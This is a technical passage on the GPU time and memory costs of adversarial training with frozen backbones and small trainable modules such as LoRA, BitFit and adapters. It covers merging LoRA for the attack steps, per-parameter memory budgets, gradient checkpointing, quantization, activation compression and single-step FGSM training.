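The amount of arithmetic in a small module is a poor guide to how long it takes to run on a GPU. A rank-32 LoRA branch on a 768 × 768 matrix does 8% as many multiplications as the matrix itself, but it reads the same input, writes an output of the same size, and then needs a separate operation to add the two outputs. The GPU also takes roughly the same time to start each operation, regardless of its size.

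Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three language models on an A100 without any attack. With LoRA, the forward pass took 37% to 77% longer than in full fine-tuning. The backward pass was also slower in five of the six comparisons, although it should have been much faster because LoRA skips the backbone's weight gradients. Forward and backward together took 11% to 47% longer. Ko attributes the slowdown to the GPU processing the adapter's operations one after another.

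Ko used batches of only four texts, where the time to start an operation matters most. Doubling the text length from 512 to 1,024 tokens cut LoRA's penalty from 36% to 11% on TinyLlama and from 47% to 30% on GPT2-medium, but barely changed it on GPT2-xl. Larger batches should therefore reduce the penalty somewhat, but they don't remove the time spent moving data, which grows with the batch.

The best evidence that the problem is not arithmetic comes from *Run LoRA Run* (Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets, 2025), which compares a faster LoRA implementation, RunLoRA, with the standard one in PEFT, a widely used library. RunLoRA gives the same outputs up to rounding, but chooses the order of multiplication that needs the least computation for each layer. It can compute Wx and B(Ax) separately, as PEFT does, or form W + BA first and multiply once. On ViT-B with rank 32 and batches of 100 images,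 RunLoRA cut the time for a forward and backward pass by 14%, from 590 milliseconds to 505. The gain reached 28% on one language model.

Their earlier preprint, *Run LoRA Run* (Cherniuk, Mikhalev and Oseledets, 2023), includes a rank-8 test on OPT-125m, a small language model, with a batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each. At that rank, LoRA accounts for less than 3% of the arithmetic, and with a batch that large, the time to start operations is negligible. RunLoRA still cut the time by 22%. Most of that saving must have come from data movement and other overhead in the standard code.

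A faster GPU can make the penalty worse. The RTX 4090 does arithmetic more than twice as fast as the RTX 3090 but moves data to and from memory only slightly faster, so large matrix products speed up more than the small modules do. This may partly explain why LoRA fared so much worse in Wang and colleagues' runs than in Yuan and colleagues' runs, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues don't state which LoRA implementation they used or how many attack steps their training had.

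Yuan and colleagues' two slowest methods show that training few parameters does not guarantee a short training time. One of them, Aurora, trains only 0.09 million parameters but took 11.48 hours, 42% longer than LoRA, which trains about 50 times as many. Yuan and colleagues attribute the delay to the many extra matrix multiplications required by the tensor decomposition Aurora uses to build its updates. Aurora was slower than full fine-tuning even against the inflated baseline, and it would take 47% longer than a baseline of 7.8 hours.

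UniPELT, which combines several kinds of module, took 13.11 hours. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its large number of additional parameters, but that can't be the main reason, because FullLoRA at rank 64 took 8.72 hours while training 9.6 million parameters, not many fewer than UniPELT's 11.4 million. The number and type of added operations matter more, and so does the backbone. On Swin-B, Aurora took 4.79 hours and UniPELT 5.07, both less than the 6.44 for full fine-tuning, although that baseline was probably inflated as well.

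Training existing weights instead can avoid the modules' overhead. Ko tested partial connection adaptation (PaCA), which updates selected columns of each weight matrix. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B without an attack took 7 hours 17 minutes with LoRA and 6 hours 4 minutes with PaCA. Average scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were almost the same, at 52.2 and 52.0. Because PaCA selects whole columns, the program can also skip computing gradients for the other weights, which it can't do with the scattered selection of Wang and colleagues. In adversarial training, PaCA would run all K attack steps at the speed of the original network, though Ko didn't test it there.

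### Merging LoRA into the backbone for the attack

Adding BA to the backbone's matrices for the duration of the attack removes LoRA's overhead from all K attack steps, and the input gradients stay the same up to rounding. Whether this pays depends on the cost of forming BA. For a d × k matrix and rank r, that takes dkr multiplications, once per batch. Leaving the branch separate takes r(d + k) multiplications per token in each forward pass and the same again in each backward pass to the input. With T tokens in the batch, merging needs less arithmetic when

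$$T > \frac{dk}{2K(d+k)}$$

The number of tokens above which merging BA into the weights saves arithmetic does not depend on the rank. For a single attack step, it is 192 for ViT-B's 768 × 768 matrices and 307 for its feed-forward matrices, so five CIFAR-10 images at 65 tokens each are enough. A batch of 128 images has 8,320 tokens, and with PGD-10, forming BA takes less than 0.4% of the arithmetic that it removes. Merging therefore saves arithmetic in practically any adversarial training run.

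Merging saves about 5% of the operations in a training step with rank-32 LoRA and PGD-10, but it could save a much larger share of the time where the LoRA modules are slow. If Wang and colleagues used ten attack steps and computed only input gradients in them, merging would have cut LoRA's time per training step by 31%, from 1.63 seconds to about 1.12. That would only match full fine-tuning. Faster modules could bring the time down a little further, to 4.3% below full fine-tuning, which is the saving that freezing allows.

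The program has to merge the weights outside the gradient calculation (in PyTorch, under `torch.no_grad()`). If it computes W + BA as a tracked part of the forward pass, PyTorch has to compute the gradient of the full-size sum to get the gradients of B and A, which requires the same large product that freezing W was supposed to remove.

A 2026 tutorial, *Why your LoRA is not memory efficient?*, measures this mistake on a single layer with 128 inputs, 256 outputs and rank 4. The backward pass took about 66,000 operations for the ordinary layer, 623,000 for LoRA with a tracked sum, and 5,900 for LoRA with separate branches. The gap is so large because the test used only one input vector, so forming BA outweighed everything else. With thousands of tokens, the tracked sum adds about as much computation per pass as one multiplication by W. In an update step, this would make LoRA about as slow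 as full fine-tuning, so it can't alone explain the 46% in Wang and colleagues' results.

To restore the weights, the tutorial's code subtracts BA again, which is fine for occasional use. But each addition and subtraction leaves a small rounding error in weights that are supposed to be frozen, and a run of 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 has 15,640 updates. Keeping a copy of the original matrices avoids the error and takes about 0.3 gigabytes of memory for ViT-B in 32-bit precision.

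FullLoRA can't use this shortcut, because it normalizes the input to each LoRA branch:

$$h = Wx + BA\left(\alpha \cdot \frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right)$$

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's features, and α and β are learned. Merging requires a fixed matrix that reproduces the output for every x. Dividing by σ(x) makes this impossible, because doubling x doubles the output of any fixed matrix but leaves the normalized input unchanged. A matrix can subtract the mean, and β only contributes a constant, so neither prevents merging.

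Yuan and colleagues note that the normalization prevents merging after training and call the additional overhead negligible. In their runs, the same modules took 8.23 hours without normalization and 8.38 with it. But as far as the paper describes, neither run merged its modules into the backbone during the attack. Merging lets ordinary LoRA run its attack steps at the speed of the plain backbone, whereas FullLoRA has to compute all its modules in every step, so its disadvantage is more than the time spent on normalization. Standard adapters can't be merged either, because they have a nonlinearity in the middle. Tuning bias terms or a sparse selection of weights leaves nothing to merge.

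### A loop to copy and how to time it

The following sketch combines these points for LoRA. `merge`, `restore`, `random_start` and `project` are placeholders, and `project` keeps the perturbation within the budget and the pixels within their valid range.

```python
for images, labels in loader:
    with torch.no_grad():
        merge(model)              # W + BA; LoRA branch off
    delta = random_start(images, eps)

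    for step in range(K):
        delta.requires_grad_(True)
        loss = loss_fn(model(images + delta), labels)
        (g,) = torch.autograd.grad(loss, delta)
        delta = project(delta.detach() + alpha * g.sign(), images, eps)

    with torch.no_grad():
        restore(model)            # original W; LoRA branch on
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = loss_fn(model(images + delta), labels)
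    loss.backward()               # trainable parameters only
    optimizer.step()
```

Other methods use the same loop without `merge` and `restore`. `detach()` matters most in linear probing. If the perturbation still requires gradients when the update begins, `backward()` will continue through the whole backbone to the pixels, and the update will take F + G instead of F. `zero_grad()` comes after the attack as a precaution. If someone later replaces `torch.autograd.grad` with a plain `backward()`, gradients from all K attack steps will accumulate in `.grad`, and without `zero_grad()` the optimizer would apply them along with the update's own gradients.

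To check the loop, you can time the attack and the update separately over a few dozen batches, after a short warm-up. The main program keeps running while the GPU processes queued work, so it must wait for the GPU to finish (`torch.cuda.synchronize()`) before each clock reading. You can then compare the attack time divided by K with the update time.

If F = G = W, an update should take 1.5 times as long as an attack step in full fine-tuning, about the same time with small modules at every depth, and half as long when only the head is trained. In Zhao and Bagchi's Swin-B runs, the ratios were 1.40 for full fine-tuning, 1.07 for BitFit, 0.99 for adapters and 0.45 for linear probing. A departure from the expected ratios usually indicates a specific fault.

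| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| In full fine-tuning, an attack step takes as long as an update | The attack computes weight gradients | Use `torch.autograd.grad`, or switch off the weights' flags during the attack |
| Freezing saves about a third of the time, whatever K is | The baseline has the same fault | Fix the baseline and time it again |
| In linear probing, the update takes as long as an attack step | The gradient still runs down to the pixels | Detach the perturbation before the update |
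| Attack steps are much slower with LoRA than without it | Small operations in every pass | Merge for the attack, or use faster LoRA code |
| LoRA's update takes as long as that of full fine-tuning | The code tracks W + BA as one matrix, or the modules are slow | Compute the branches separately, then time the update again |
| Stored gradients are not zero just before the update's `backward()` | The attack has added to them | Call `zero_grad()` after the attack |

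A profiler can confirm the first fault. For convolutions, the names of the GPU operations often include "dgrad" for input gradients and "wgrad" for weight gradients, and an attack step should show no "wgrad" operations. Linear layers use general matrix products for both, so one has to count the products instead. An attack step should run two per linear layer, one forward and one backward.

A reader who has only the published paper can still compare the reported saving with 1/(2K + 3), which is close to the most that small modules at every depth can save. A much larger figure suggests that the baseline computes weight gradients during the attack, unless the runs also differed in batch size, numerical precision or number of epochs. The reader can also look for results from a training loss that adds a clean pass, such as MART. The difference in running time is the time taken by one full forward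 and backward pass, which the reader can use to work out how long an attack step takes.

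## Budgeting GPU memory

Freezing the backbone removes most of the memory that depends on the number of trainable parameters, but much less of the memory that depends on the images. The saving therefore varies a lot between runs. For an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with Adam, it cuts the parameter-related memory from 128 GB to about 17 GB. For adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a peak of 6.551 GiB with full fine-tuning and 6.129 GiB with LoRA, a saving of 6%. (A GiB is about 1.07 GB.)

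### Bytes per parameter

A frozen parameter takes up memory only for its weight, while a trainable parameter also needs memory for its gradient and optimizer state.

| Bytes per parameter | SGD with momentum, 32-bit | Adam, mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Optimizer state | 4 | 8 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | none | 4 |
| **Total if trainable** | **12** | **16** |
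| **Total if frozen** | **4** | **2** |

Mixed-precision training does most arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Adam's two running averages usually stay in 32 bits. Many programs also keep a 32-bit master copy of each trainable weight, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that only some setups keep this copy. Without it, a trainable parameter takes 12 bytes. A frozen weight takes two bytes if the program loads the backbone in 16-bit form, or four if it loads 32-bit weights and converts them in each pass.

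The next table applies these figures to ViT-B with rank-32 LoRA (4.7 million parameters) and to an 8-billion-parameter language model with 40 million LoRA parameters.

| | ViT-B, SGD, full | ViT-B, SGD, LoRA | 8B model, Adam, full | 8B model, Adam, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 341 MB | 360 MB | 16 GB | 16.1 GB |
| Gradients | 341 MB | 19 MB | 16 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Optimizer state | 341 MB | 19 MB | 64 GB | 0.3 GB |
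| Master copy | none | none | 32 GB | 0.2 GB |
| **Total** | **1,022 MB** | **397 MB** | **128 GB** | **about 17 GB** |

With LoRA, the frozen weights make up 86% of the total for ViT-B and 96% for the language model, so training even fewer parameters saves little. For example, lowering the LoRA rank from 32 to 8 would save about 42 MB on ViT-B.

### What a frozen network still stores

These totals exclude activations. PyTorch determines during the forward pass what to keep for the backward pass. A reply in the forum thread *Question on Handling Activation Tensors in PEFT Memory Management with LoRA* explains that PyTorch records an operation only if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. In an attack, the pixels require a gradient, so PyTorch records every layer of the backbone, frozen or not.

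PyTorch can still discard the input x of a frozen linear layer, because passing the gradient back through the layer doesn't use x. It has to keep values for the nonlinearities, attention, and normalization, which divides by the spread of its input.

The following count is for one block of a standard Vision Transformer with width d (768 for ViT-B). It assumes a fused attention routine, such as FlashAttention, that recomputes the attention scores instead of storing them.

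| Stored in the forward pass | Numbers per token | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of the two normalization layers | 2d | input gradient |
| Queries, keys and values | 3d | input gradient |
| Output of attention | d | both gradients |
| Input of the nonlinearity | 4d | input gradient |
| Input of the query, key and value matrices | d | weight gradient |
| Input of the first feed-forward matrix | d | weight gradient |
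| Input of the second feed-forward matrix | 4d | weight gradient |

Full fine-tuning stores all 16d numbers, while an attack on a frozen network needs 10d. Freezing can therefore remove at most about 37% of the activations. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly the same split, with nonlinear modules accounting for about 63% of the activation memory in a Vision Transformer.

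LoRA gives up most of this saving. For a layer that computes Wx + BAx, the gradients of the two thin matrices are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = (B^\top g)\,x^\top$$

Computing the gradient for B needs only Ax, which has r numbers per token. Computing the gradient for A needs the full-width input x, which PyTorch could discard if only the frozen W used it. Freezing A and training only B removes the need to store x. *MemFLoRA* (2026), a LoRA variant for convolutional networks, does this to keep activation memory low. Freezing A also makes the update less flexible, and its effect on robustness can't be inferred from the memory savings.

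Training a bias requires no stored inputs, because its gradient is g summed over the tokens. Training an adapter requires storing the adapter's own input but not the inputs of the backbone's matrices. These rules give the following estimates for the update step, with 32-bit activations and a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images at 65 tokens each.

| Trained parameters (ViT-B) | Numbers per token and block | Activations |
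|---|---|---|
| All weights, or a scattered subset | 16d | 4.6 GiB |
| LoRA, rank 32, on five matrices | 16.2d | 4.6 GiB |
| Adapters, two per block, m = 64 | 12.3d | 3.5 GiB |
| LoRA with A frozen | 10.2d | 2.9 GiB |
| Bias terms | 10d | 2.9 GiB |
| Classification head | almost none | almost none |

In visual prompt tuning, each prompt token adds activations in every block. How the activation memory compares with that of full fine-tuning depends on how many tokens an image has. Xiao and colleagues describe it as largely unchanged, but adding 50 prompts to the 65 tokens of a CIFAR-10 image raises memory use from 2.9 GiB for the frozen network to 5.1 GiB, more than full fine-tuning uses.

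The number of trainable parameters is therefore a poor guide to memory. In *Activation-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Sequence-Compressed Low-Rank Subspaces*, Tenison, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with IA3, which multiplies activations by learned vectors. On reasoning tasks with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, IA3 trained 0.01% of the parameters and used 19.83 GB, while LoRA trained 0.45% and used 19.06 GB. IA3 used more memory because it has to keep the full-width activations that its vectors multiply. With texts of 5,120 tokens, Tenison and colleagues estimate that LoRA needed about 36 GB for activations and 0.07 GB for its gradients and optimizer state.

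### Why more attack steps do not raise the peak

PGD-10 takes far longer than PGD-1 but needs no more memory. In each attack step, `torch.autograd.grad` frees the stored activations as the backward pass goes through the layers. Only the perturbation carries over to the next step, and for 128 CIFAR-10 images it takes 1.6 MB. The peak memory for the whole training step is therefore the peak for one attack step or for the update step, whichever is larger.

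This holds only if the program frees each graph, PyTorch's record of the operations and their stored activations. With `create_graph=True`, PyTorch keeps what it needs to differentiate through the attack itself. With ten attack steps, it would hold 11 sets of activations at once, or about 50 GiB in the ViT-B example. Treating the finished perturbation as fixed data avoids this.

Memory use peaks in either the attack step or the update, depending on the method. With LoRA merged into the backbone for the attack, an attack step stores 10d numbers per token per block and the update stores 16.2d, so the update sets the peak. With full fine-tuning, both steps store 16d unless the program switches off `requires_grad` for the weights during the attack. Using `torch.autograd.grad` doesn't reduce this storage, because PyTorch has already stored the layer inputs before that call.

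An ordinary linear probe stores almost no activations, since nothing in the backbone requires a gradient. In adversarial training, it has to store the backbone's activations because the attack needs gradients with respect to the input. This raises its peak memory to 2.9 GiB, the same as for bias tuning. Any method that trains only the upper layers loses its memory advantage for the same reason.

Memory measurements from training without an attack give a rough idea of how large that advantage can be. Toktassyn and Park (2026) fine-tuned several networks on CIFAR-100 in *Efficient PEFT Methods with Adaptive Checkpointing for Vision Models and VLMs*, using batches of 32 and images enlarged to 224 pixels. The table gives peak memory for ViT-S, a small Vision Transformer, and TinyViT, whose first layers are convolutional.

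| Peak memory, no attack | ViT-S | TinyViT |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1,944 MiB | 4,855 MiB |
| LoRA | 1,857 MiB | 2,170 MiB |
| BitFit | 1,325 MiB | 4,160 MiB |

BitFit used a lot of memory on TinyViT but the least of the three methods on ViT-S. Toktassyn and Park attribute its high use on TinyViT to the trainable biases in every layer, which require activations to be kept in memory throughout the network. That doesn't explain the difference, because BitFit trains biases throughout ViT-S too. A better explanation combines two effects. BitFit doesn't need the inputs of linear layers, which saves memory on both networks. On TinyViT, however, the first convolutional stage alone takes up about 2,500 MiB in full fine-tuning. BitFit trains biases in that stage, while the LoRA modules probably all sit above it, so ordinary LoRA training can skip storing its activations. In adversarial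 training, LoRA would lose most of this advantage, because the attack's gradients have to pass through the convolutional stage to reach the pixels.

Gradients from the previous update can also add to the peak. In the training loop of the previous section, they stay in memory throughout the attack because `zero_grad()` comes after it. A second `zero_grad()` call right after `optimizer.step()` frees them before the attack, since PyTorch deletes gradients by default instead of setting them to zero. In full fine-tuning, this saves 341 MB during the attack for ViT-B and 16 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. With a frozen backbone, it saves very little.

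The choice of training loss can raise peak GPU memory, unlike the number of attack steps. MART computes its loss from both a clean pass and an adversarial pass, so the activations of both must be in memory when the backward pass begins. This roughly doubles the activation memory of the update step.

To find out which step sets the peak, a program can call `torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()` before the attack and again before the update, and read `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` after each step. It's wise to leave some room above the measured peak, because PyTorch reserves memory in blocks and fragmentation can make a run fail before the total reaches the limit. Toktassyn and Park left a margin of 10%.

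### Checking the budget against measured peaks

Wang and colleagues measured the peak memory of three methods on ViT-B, using SGD with momentum on an RTX 4090. They call their sparse selection method SAFT (sparse adversarial fine-tuning).

| Method | Peak memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6.551 GiB | |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 6.129 GiB | 0.422 GiB |
| SAFT | 5.582 GiB | 0.969 GiB |

In full fine-tuning, weights, gradients and momentum account for at most 0.95 GiB of peak memory. The remaining 5.6 GiB, or 85%, must be mostly activations. By the count above, activations for a batch of 128 images would take about 4.6 GiB, so 5.6 GiB is plausible for a somewhat larger batch or for code that stores attention scores.

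LoRA's saving fits the budget reasonably well. Freezing removes 0.58 GiB of parameter-related memory if the gradients are present at the peak, and 0.28 GiB if they aren't. The measured saving lies between the two.

SAFT's saving is harder to account for. Let N be the number of parameters, k the number of optimizer values per parameter and ρ the fraction of parameters trained. Wang and colleagues calculate that SAFT saves at least

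$$4kN(1-\rho)\ \text{bytes}$$

This covers only the optimizer state, because SAFT still computes the full gradient before masking it. For ViT-B with momentum, k is 1 and ρ is 3.6%, which gives 0.31 GiB. Even removing every gradient and every momentum value would save only 0.63 GiB, so at least a third of the 0.969 GiB saving must have come from something else. Wang and colleagues don't break down the peak memory, so expecting the same saving elsewhere would be risky.

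Smaller activations are an unlikely explanation, because SAFT trains scattered weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices, and the backward pass needs the full input to any matrix with even one trainable weight. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports peak memory for a method that gradually freezes parts of a network. On a small Vision Transformer, full fine-tuning peaked at 5.56 GB. Masking the updates alone gave a peak of 5.73 GB, and also marking wholly frozen tensors as non-trainable reduced it to 3.97 GB.

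Peak memory over the whole run matters for that method because training begins with all parameters active. The run needs 5.78 GB at its peak, and a GPU with less memory can't start it. Similarly, SAFT collects gradient totals in the epoch before sparse training. If the program keeps them on the GPU, they take another 4 bytes per weight, or 0.32 GiB for ViT-B, so this selection epoch could need as much memory as full adversarial training, or more.

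A mask also takes up memory. In principle it needs one bit per weight, but *NeuroAda* (2025) points out that PyTorch stores each true-or-false value as a whole byte. A mask for ViT-B therefore takes 85 MB, about a quarter of the momentum memory that SAFT removes.

### When freezing saves a large share

The savings under this formula grow with model size. With Adam, SAFT would save 2.18 GiB on ViT-L (304 million parameters) and 4.54 GiB on ViT-H (632 million). Using momentum instead of Adam halves these savings. LoRA also avoids storing gradients for the frozen weights, so with 32-bit Adam it can save up to 12 bytes per frozen parameter, compared with 8 in this formula.

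Whether a few gibibytes matter depends on the size of the activations. Parameters grow with the square of the width d, while activations grow in proportion to d and to the number of tokens in the batch. A block has about 12d² parameters and stores about 16d numbers per token in full fine-tuning. With B images per batch and T tokens per image, the memory that freezing removes in 32-bit training with momentum, relative to the activations, is about

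$$\frac{8 \times 12d^2}{4 \times 16d \times BT} = \frac{1.5\,d}{BT}$$

Depth does not affect the ratio because both quantities grow in proportion to it. The ratio rises with model width and falls with batch size, image resolution and text length. For ViT-B with 128 CIFAR-10 images, it is 14%. At 224 pixels, each image has 197 tokens instead of 65, and the ratio drops to 5%.

With Adam in mixed precision, freezing a parameter saves 14 bytes and each activation takes two, so the ratio of memory saved by freezing to activation memory becomes 5.25d/(BT). For ViT-H, with width d = 1,280, T = 257 tokens per image and batch size B = 16, the ratio is 1.6, so freezing saves more memory than the activations use.

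SAFT saves a smaller share of total memory as the batch size or the number of tokens per image grows. Wang and colleagues cite their large batch and 65 tokens per image as reasons their setting is the least favorable case for SAFT, but the small number of tokens makes it more favorable. At the same batch size, images with 197 tokens would take three times as much activation memory, and SAFT would save a smaller share of the total.

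### Gradient checkpointing

If the activations don't fit in memory, the usual remedy is gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few activations, typically the input to each block, and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In the ViT-B example, this cuts activation memory from 4.6 GiB to about 0.7 GiB, which holds the inputs of the 12 blocks and all the activations inside the one block being recomputed.

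Recomputing activations adds a forward pass F to every backward pass. Toktassyn and Park calculate an overhead of 33% for ordinary full fine-tuning, where a step goes from three units of compute to four. The relative overhead is larger with a frozen backbone, because the original step is smaller without the backbone's weight gradients. In adversarial training, every attack step also needs the extra forward pass.

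| Setting | Units without | Units with | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Ordinary training, modules at every depth | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| PGD-7, full fine-tuning | 17 | 25 | 47% |
| PGD-7, modules at every depth | 16 | 24 | 50% |
| PGD-7, modules at every depth, update only | 16 | 17 | 6% |

Checkpointing all eight passes would add 5.7 hours to Zhao and Bagchi's 13.5-hour adversarial run on Swin-B, far more than the half hour BitFit saved, because one forward pass over the whole run takes about 43 minutes.

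Measured overheads are somewhat lower than these estimates. When Yang, Shi and colleagues trained ViT-B with rank-4 LoRA and no adversarial attack, checkpointing cut peak memory from 3,827 to 1,252 MiB. Speed fell from 288 to 229 images per second, so each image took 26% longer. On ViT-S, Toktassyn and Park measured energy overheads of 17% for full fine-tuning and 39% for LoRA.

Checkpointing only the update, as in the last row of the table, is a compromise that adds only one extra forward pass per training step. With LoRA merged for the attack, the update stores about 60% more activations than an attack step. Checkpointing the update lowers peak activation memory to that of an attack step, from 4.6 to 2.9 GiB in the ViT-B example. Reducing the peak further requires checkpointing the attack steps as well.

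Checkpointing also increases the percentage of memory that freezing saves, because it shrinks activation memory, which freezing barely affects. On ViT-S, LoRA used 4% less memory than full fine-tuning without checkpointing and 41% less with it (244 MiB compared with 414 MiB).

Toktassyn and Park propose *adaptive checkpointing*, which recomputes only as much as the memory limit requires. Before each layer, the program checks how much memory is in use. Once memory use exceeds a set fraction of the limit, the program checkpoints that layer and all later ones in the forward pass. The fraction starts at 0.9 and goes down in steps of 0.1 until a few trial batches fit with a margin. With a 2 GB limit, the fraction settled at 0.5, and on ViT-S the program checkpointed layers 7 to 12.

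| ViT-S on CIFAR-100 | Peak, all layers checkpointed | Extra energy | Peak, adaptive | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 414 MiB | 17% | 1,110 MiB | 24% |
| LoRA | 244 MiB | 39% | 1,074 MiB | 30% |
| BitFit | 239 MiB | 30% | 1,072 MiB | 9% |

For full fine-tuning, the adaptive version was worse on both counts. It did best with BitFit, which stores fewer activations and so reaches the threshold later. An attack step on a frozen network stores about the same activations as BitFit, so the method may suit adversarial training. The program would checkpoint few layers in the K attack steps and more in the update step. However, Toktassyn and Park tested only ordinary training. The method also failed on TinyViT, whose first stage uses more memory than several later layers combined. Full fine-tuning with adaptive checkpointing ran out of memory there at the normal batch size,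 and the other fine-tuning methods used more energy with adaptive checkpointing than with every layer checkpointed.

A hand-written backward pass can reduce memory further without changing the gradients. *Memory-Efficient Structured Backpropagation for On-Device LLM Fine-Tuning* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents one for LoRA on language models. It stores only block outputs, recomputes even the small product Ax, and releases each block's intermediate values as soon as possible. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, it cut peak memory from 361 MB with ordinary checkpointing to 136 MB, but increased the time per step from 0.68 to 0.86 seconds. In adversarial training, the attack steps compute no LoRA gradients, so they would benefit only from the earlier release of intermediate values.

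### A quantized backbone

Quantization shrinks the frozen weights, which checkpointing does not affect. QLoRA stores these weights in 4 bits each and trains ordinary LoRA modules on top. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduces them from 16 GB to about 4 GB, plus some scaling constants. Small vision models benefit little. On ViT-S, QLoRA lowered peak memory from LoRA's 1,857 MiB to 1,766 MiB.

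The program has to convert the quantized weights back to a higher precision whenever it multiplies by them, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. With PGD-7, it converts the whole backbone 16 times per training step. Other differences can hide this slowdown. In Toktassyn and Park's runs on ViT-S, QLoRA took 25.4 minutes and LoRA took 32.4, probably because QLoRA did its matrix products in 16-bit precision.

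Quantizing the backbone also makes it hard to merge LoRA for the attack. Merging BA into 4-bit weights would lose most of the small update to rounding, and merging it into a 16-bit copy would use up the memory that quantization saved. Without merging, all K attack steps have to run the LoRA branches separately, which adds the overhead described in the previous section.

The rounding also changes the network under attack. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that rank-r LoRA can't restore a weight matrix whose rounding error has rank above r, which is the usual case. LoRA modules trained on quantized weights are therefore fitted to a slightly different network, and anyone who later attaches them to the original weights should remeasure robust accuracy.

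### Compressed activations

Activation compression keeps all the activations but stores them less precisely. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested two versions on the same ViT-B they used for checkpointing. Mesa, an earlier method, stores the inputs of the nonlinearity and normalization layers in 8 bits. It lowered peak memory from 3,827 to 2,853 MiB but slowed training about as much as checkpointing did. Their own method leaves the forward pass unchanged and replaces the slope of the nonlinearity with a step function of four values, which takes 2 bits per number to store. It also lets normalization layers share stored values with the linear layers after them. This lowered the peak to 2,717 MiB without slowing training.

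In *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) stored each activation matrix as a product of two thin matrices. In their LoRA baseline for ViT-B, with a batch size of 1,024, activations took up 28.08 of the 28.28 GB in use.

| ViT-B on CIFAR-100 | Activation memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 28.08 GB | 88.94% |
| Compressed to 1/2 of the full rank | 4.77 GB | 88.27% |
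| Compressed to 1/4 | 3.89 GB | 87.10% |
| Compressed to 1/8 | 3.45 GB | 81.03% |
| Compressed to 1/16 | 3.24 GB | 75.97% |

Most of the 83% reduction in memory must come from checkpointing, because halving the rank can't save that much by itself. Shi and colleagues also applied checkpointing inside each block. Compression beyond one half saved at most another 1.5 GB and lowered accuracy by up to 12 points.

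Approximate activations can do more harm in adversarial training than in standard training. They make the input gradient approximate, and errors can build up as they propagate back to the pixels. PGD follows the sign of each pixel's gradient, so an error that flips the sign moves the pixel the wrong way. This weakens the attack, and the network trains on easier examples than intended. Compressing activations only during the update step avoids this problem, but the attack steps then store uncompressed activations and determine peak memory. Neither of the two papers tested compression under attack. In any case, the final robustness test should use exact gradients.

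Storing activations in 16 bits instead of 32 halves their memory. The main risk is that a small input gradient can round to zero in the common fp16 format, and then the pixel doesn't change. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass prevents this and doesn't change the attack, because the gradient's sign stays the same. The bf16 format covers a much wider range of values, so it rarely needs the constant.

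### Smaller batches

In adversarial training, splitting the batch usually saves memory with the least extra computation. With gradient accumulation, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the program runs several small batches, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once. Splitting 128 images into four groups of 32 cuts the activation memory to a quarter. The program attacks and trains on each group in turn, so splitting adds no arithmetic, however many attack steps there are, whereas checkpointing adds about 50%.

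Splitting a batch into groups gives the same result in a Vision Transformer as processing the full batch at once, up to rounding, if the program divides each group's loss by the number of groups. The attack on one image doesn't depend on the others, and the weights don't change between groups. Networks with batch normalization are an exception, because they normalize each image using statistics from its group.

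Splitting the batch into groups uses the GPU less efficiently. With PGD-7, four groups require 32 forward and backward passes per update instead of eight, and each pass has to start all its operations again. This affects unmerged LoRA most, since its many small operations already take a disproportionate amount of time. The program can merge BA once before attacking all four groups, but it then has to store the finished perturbations until the updates.

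*Gradient Under Microscope* (2026) reports that gradient accumulation made training about 23% faster with Adam on one model. Training was faster because the optimizer ran less often for the same number of images. The gain would be much smaller in adversarial training, where the optimizer does only a small part of the work in each step, especially with a frozen backbone.

With gradient accumulation, `zero_grad()` must run once per full batch, because calling it before every group would erase the earlier groups' gradients. It therefore no longer clears the parameter gradients that a plain `backward()` adds during each attack. If the program attacks and trains on each group in turn, the accumulated gradients also stay in memory during the next group's attack. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they take 16 GB with full fine-tuning and less than 0.1 GB with LoRA.

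## Replacing many attack steps with one

Taking fewer attack steps shortens the attack, which freezing the backbone does not do. With full fine-tuning, going from PGD-7 to a single attack step cuts the compute for a training step by 71%, from 17 units to 5, where one unit is the compute for a forward pass. Freezing the backbone then saves a larger share of the compute than it would with PGD-7.

Single-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, so its budget has to include monitoring for this.

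### FGSM with and without a random start

FGSM training uses the ordinary training loop with K = 1, a step size of ε and no random start.

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter added a random start to FGSM. They add uniform noise between −ε and ε, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take a step of 1.25ε and clip the total change to ε. If ε is 8 pixel levels, the step is 10. When the gradient pushes upward, a pixel that starts at +3 would reach +13 but is clipped to +8, while one that starts at −5 ends at +5. If the noise doesn't affect the gradient's sign, 62.5% of pixels change by 8 levels and the average change is 6.9. The network therefore trains on perturbations of varied size, whereas plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8.

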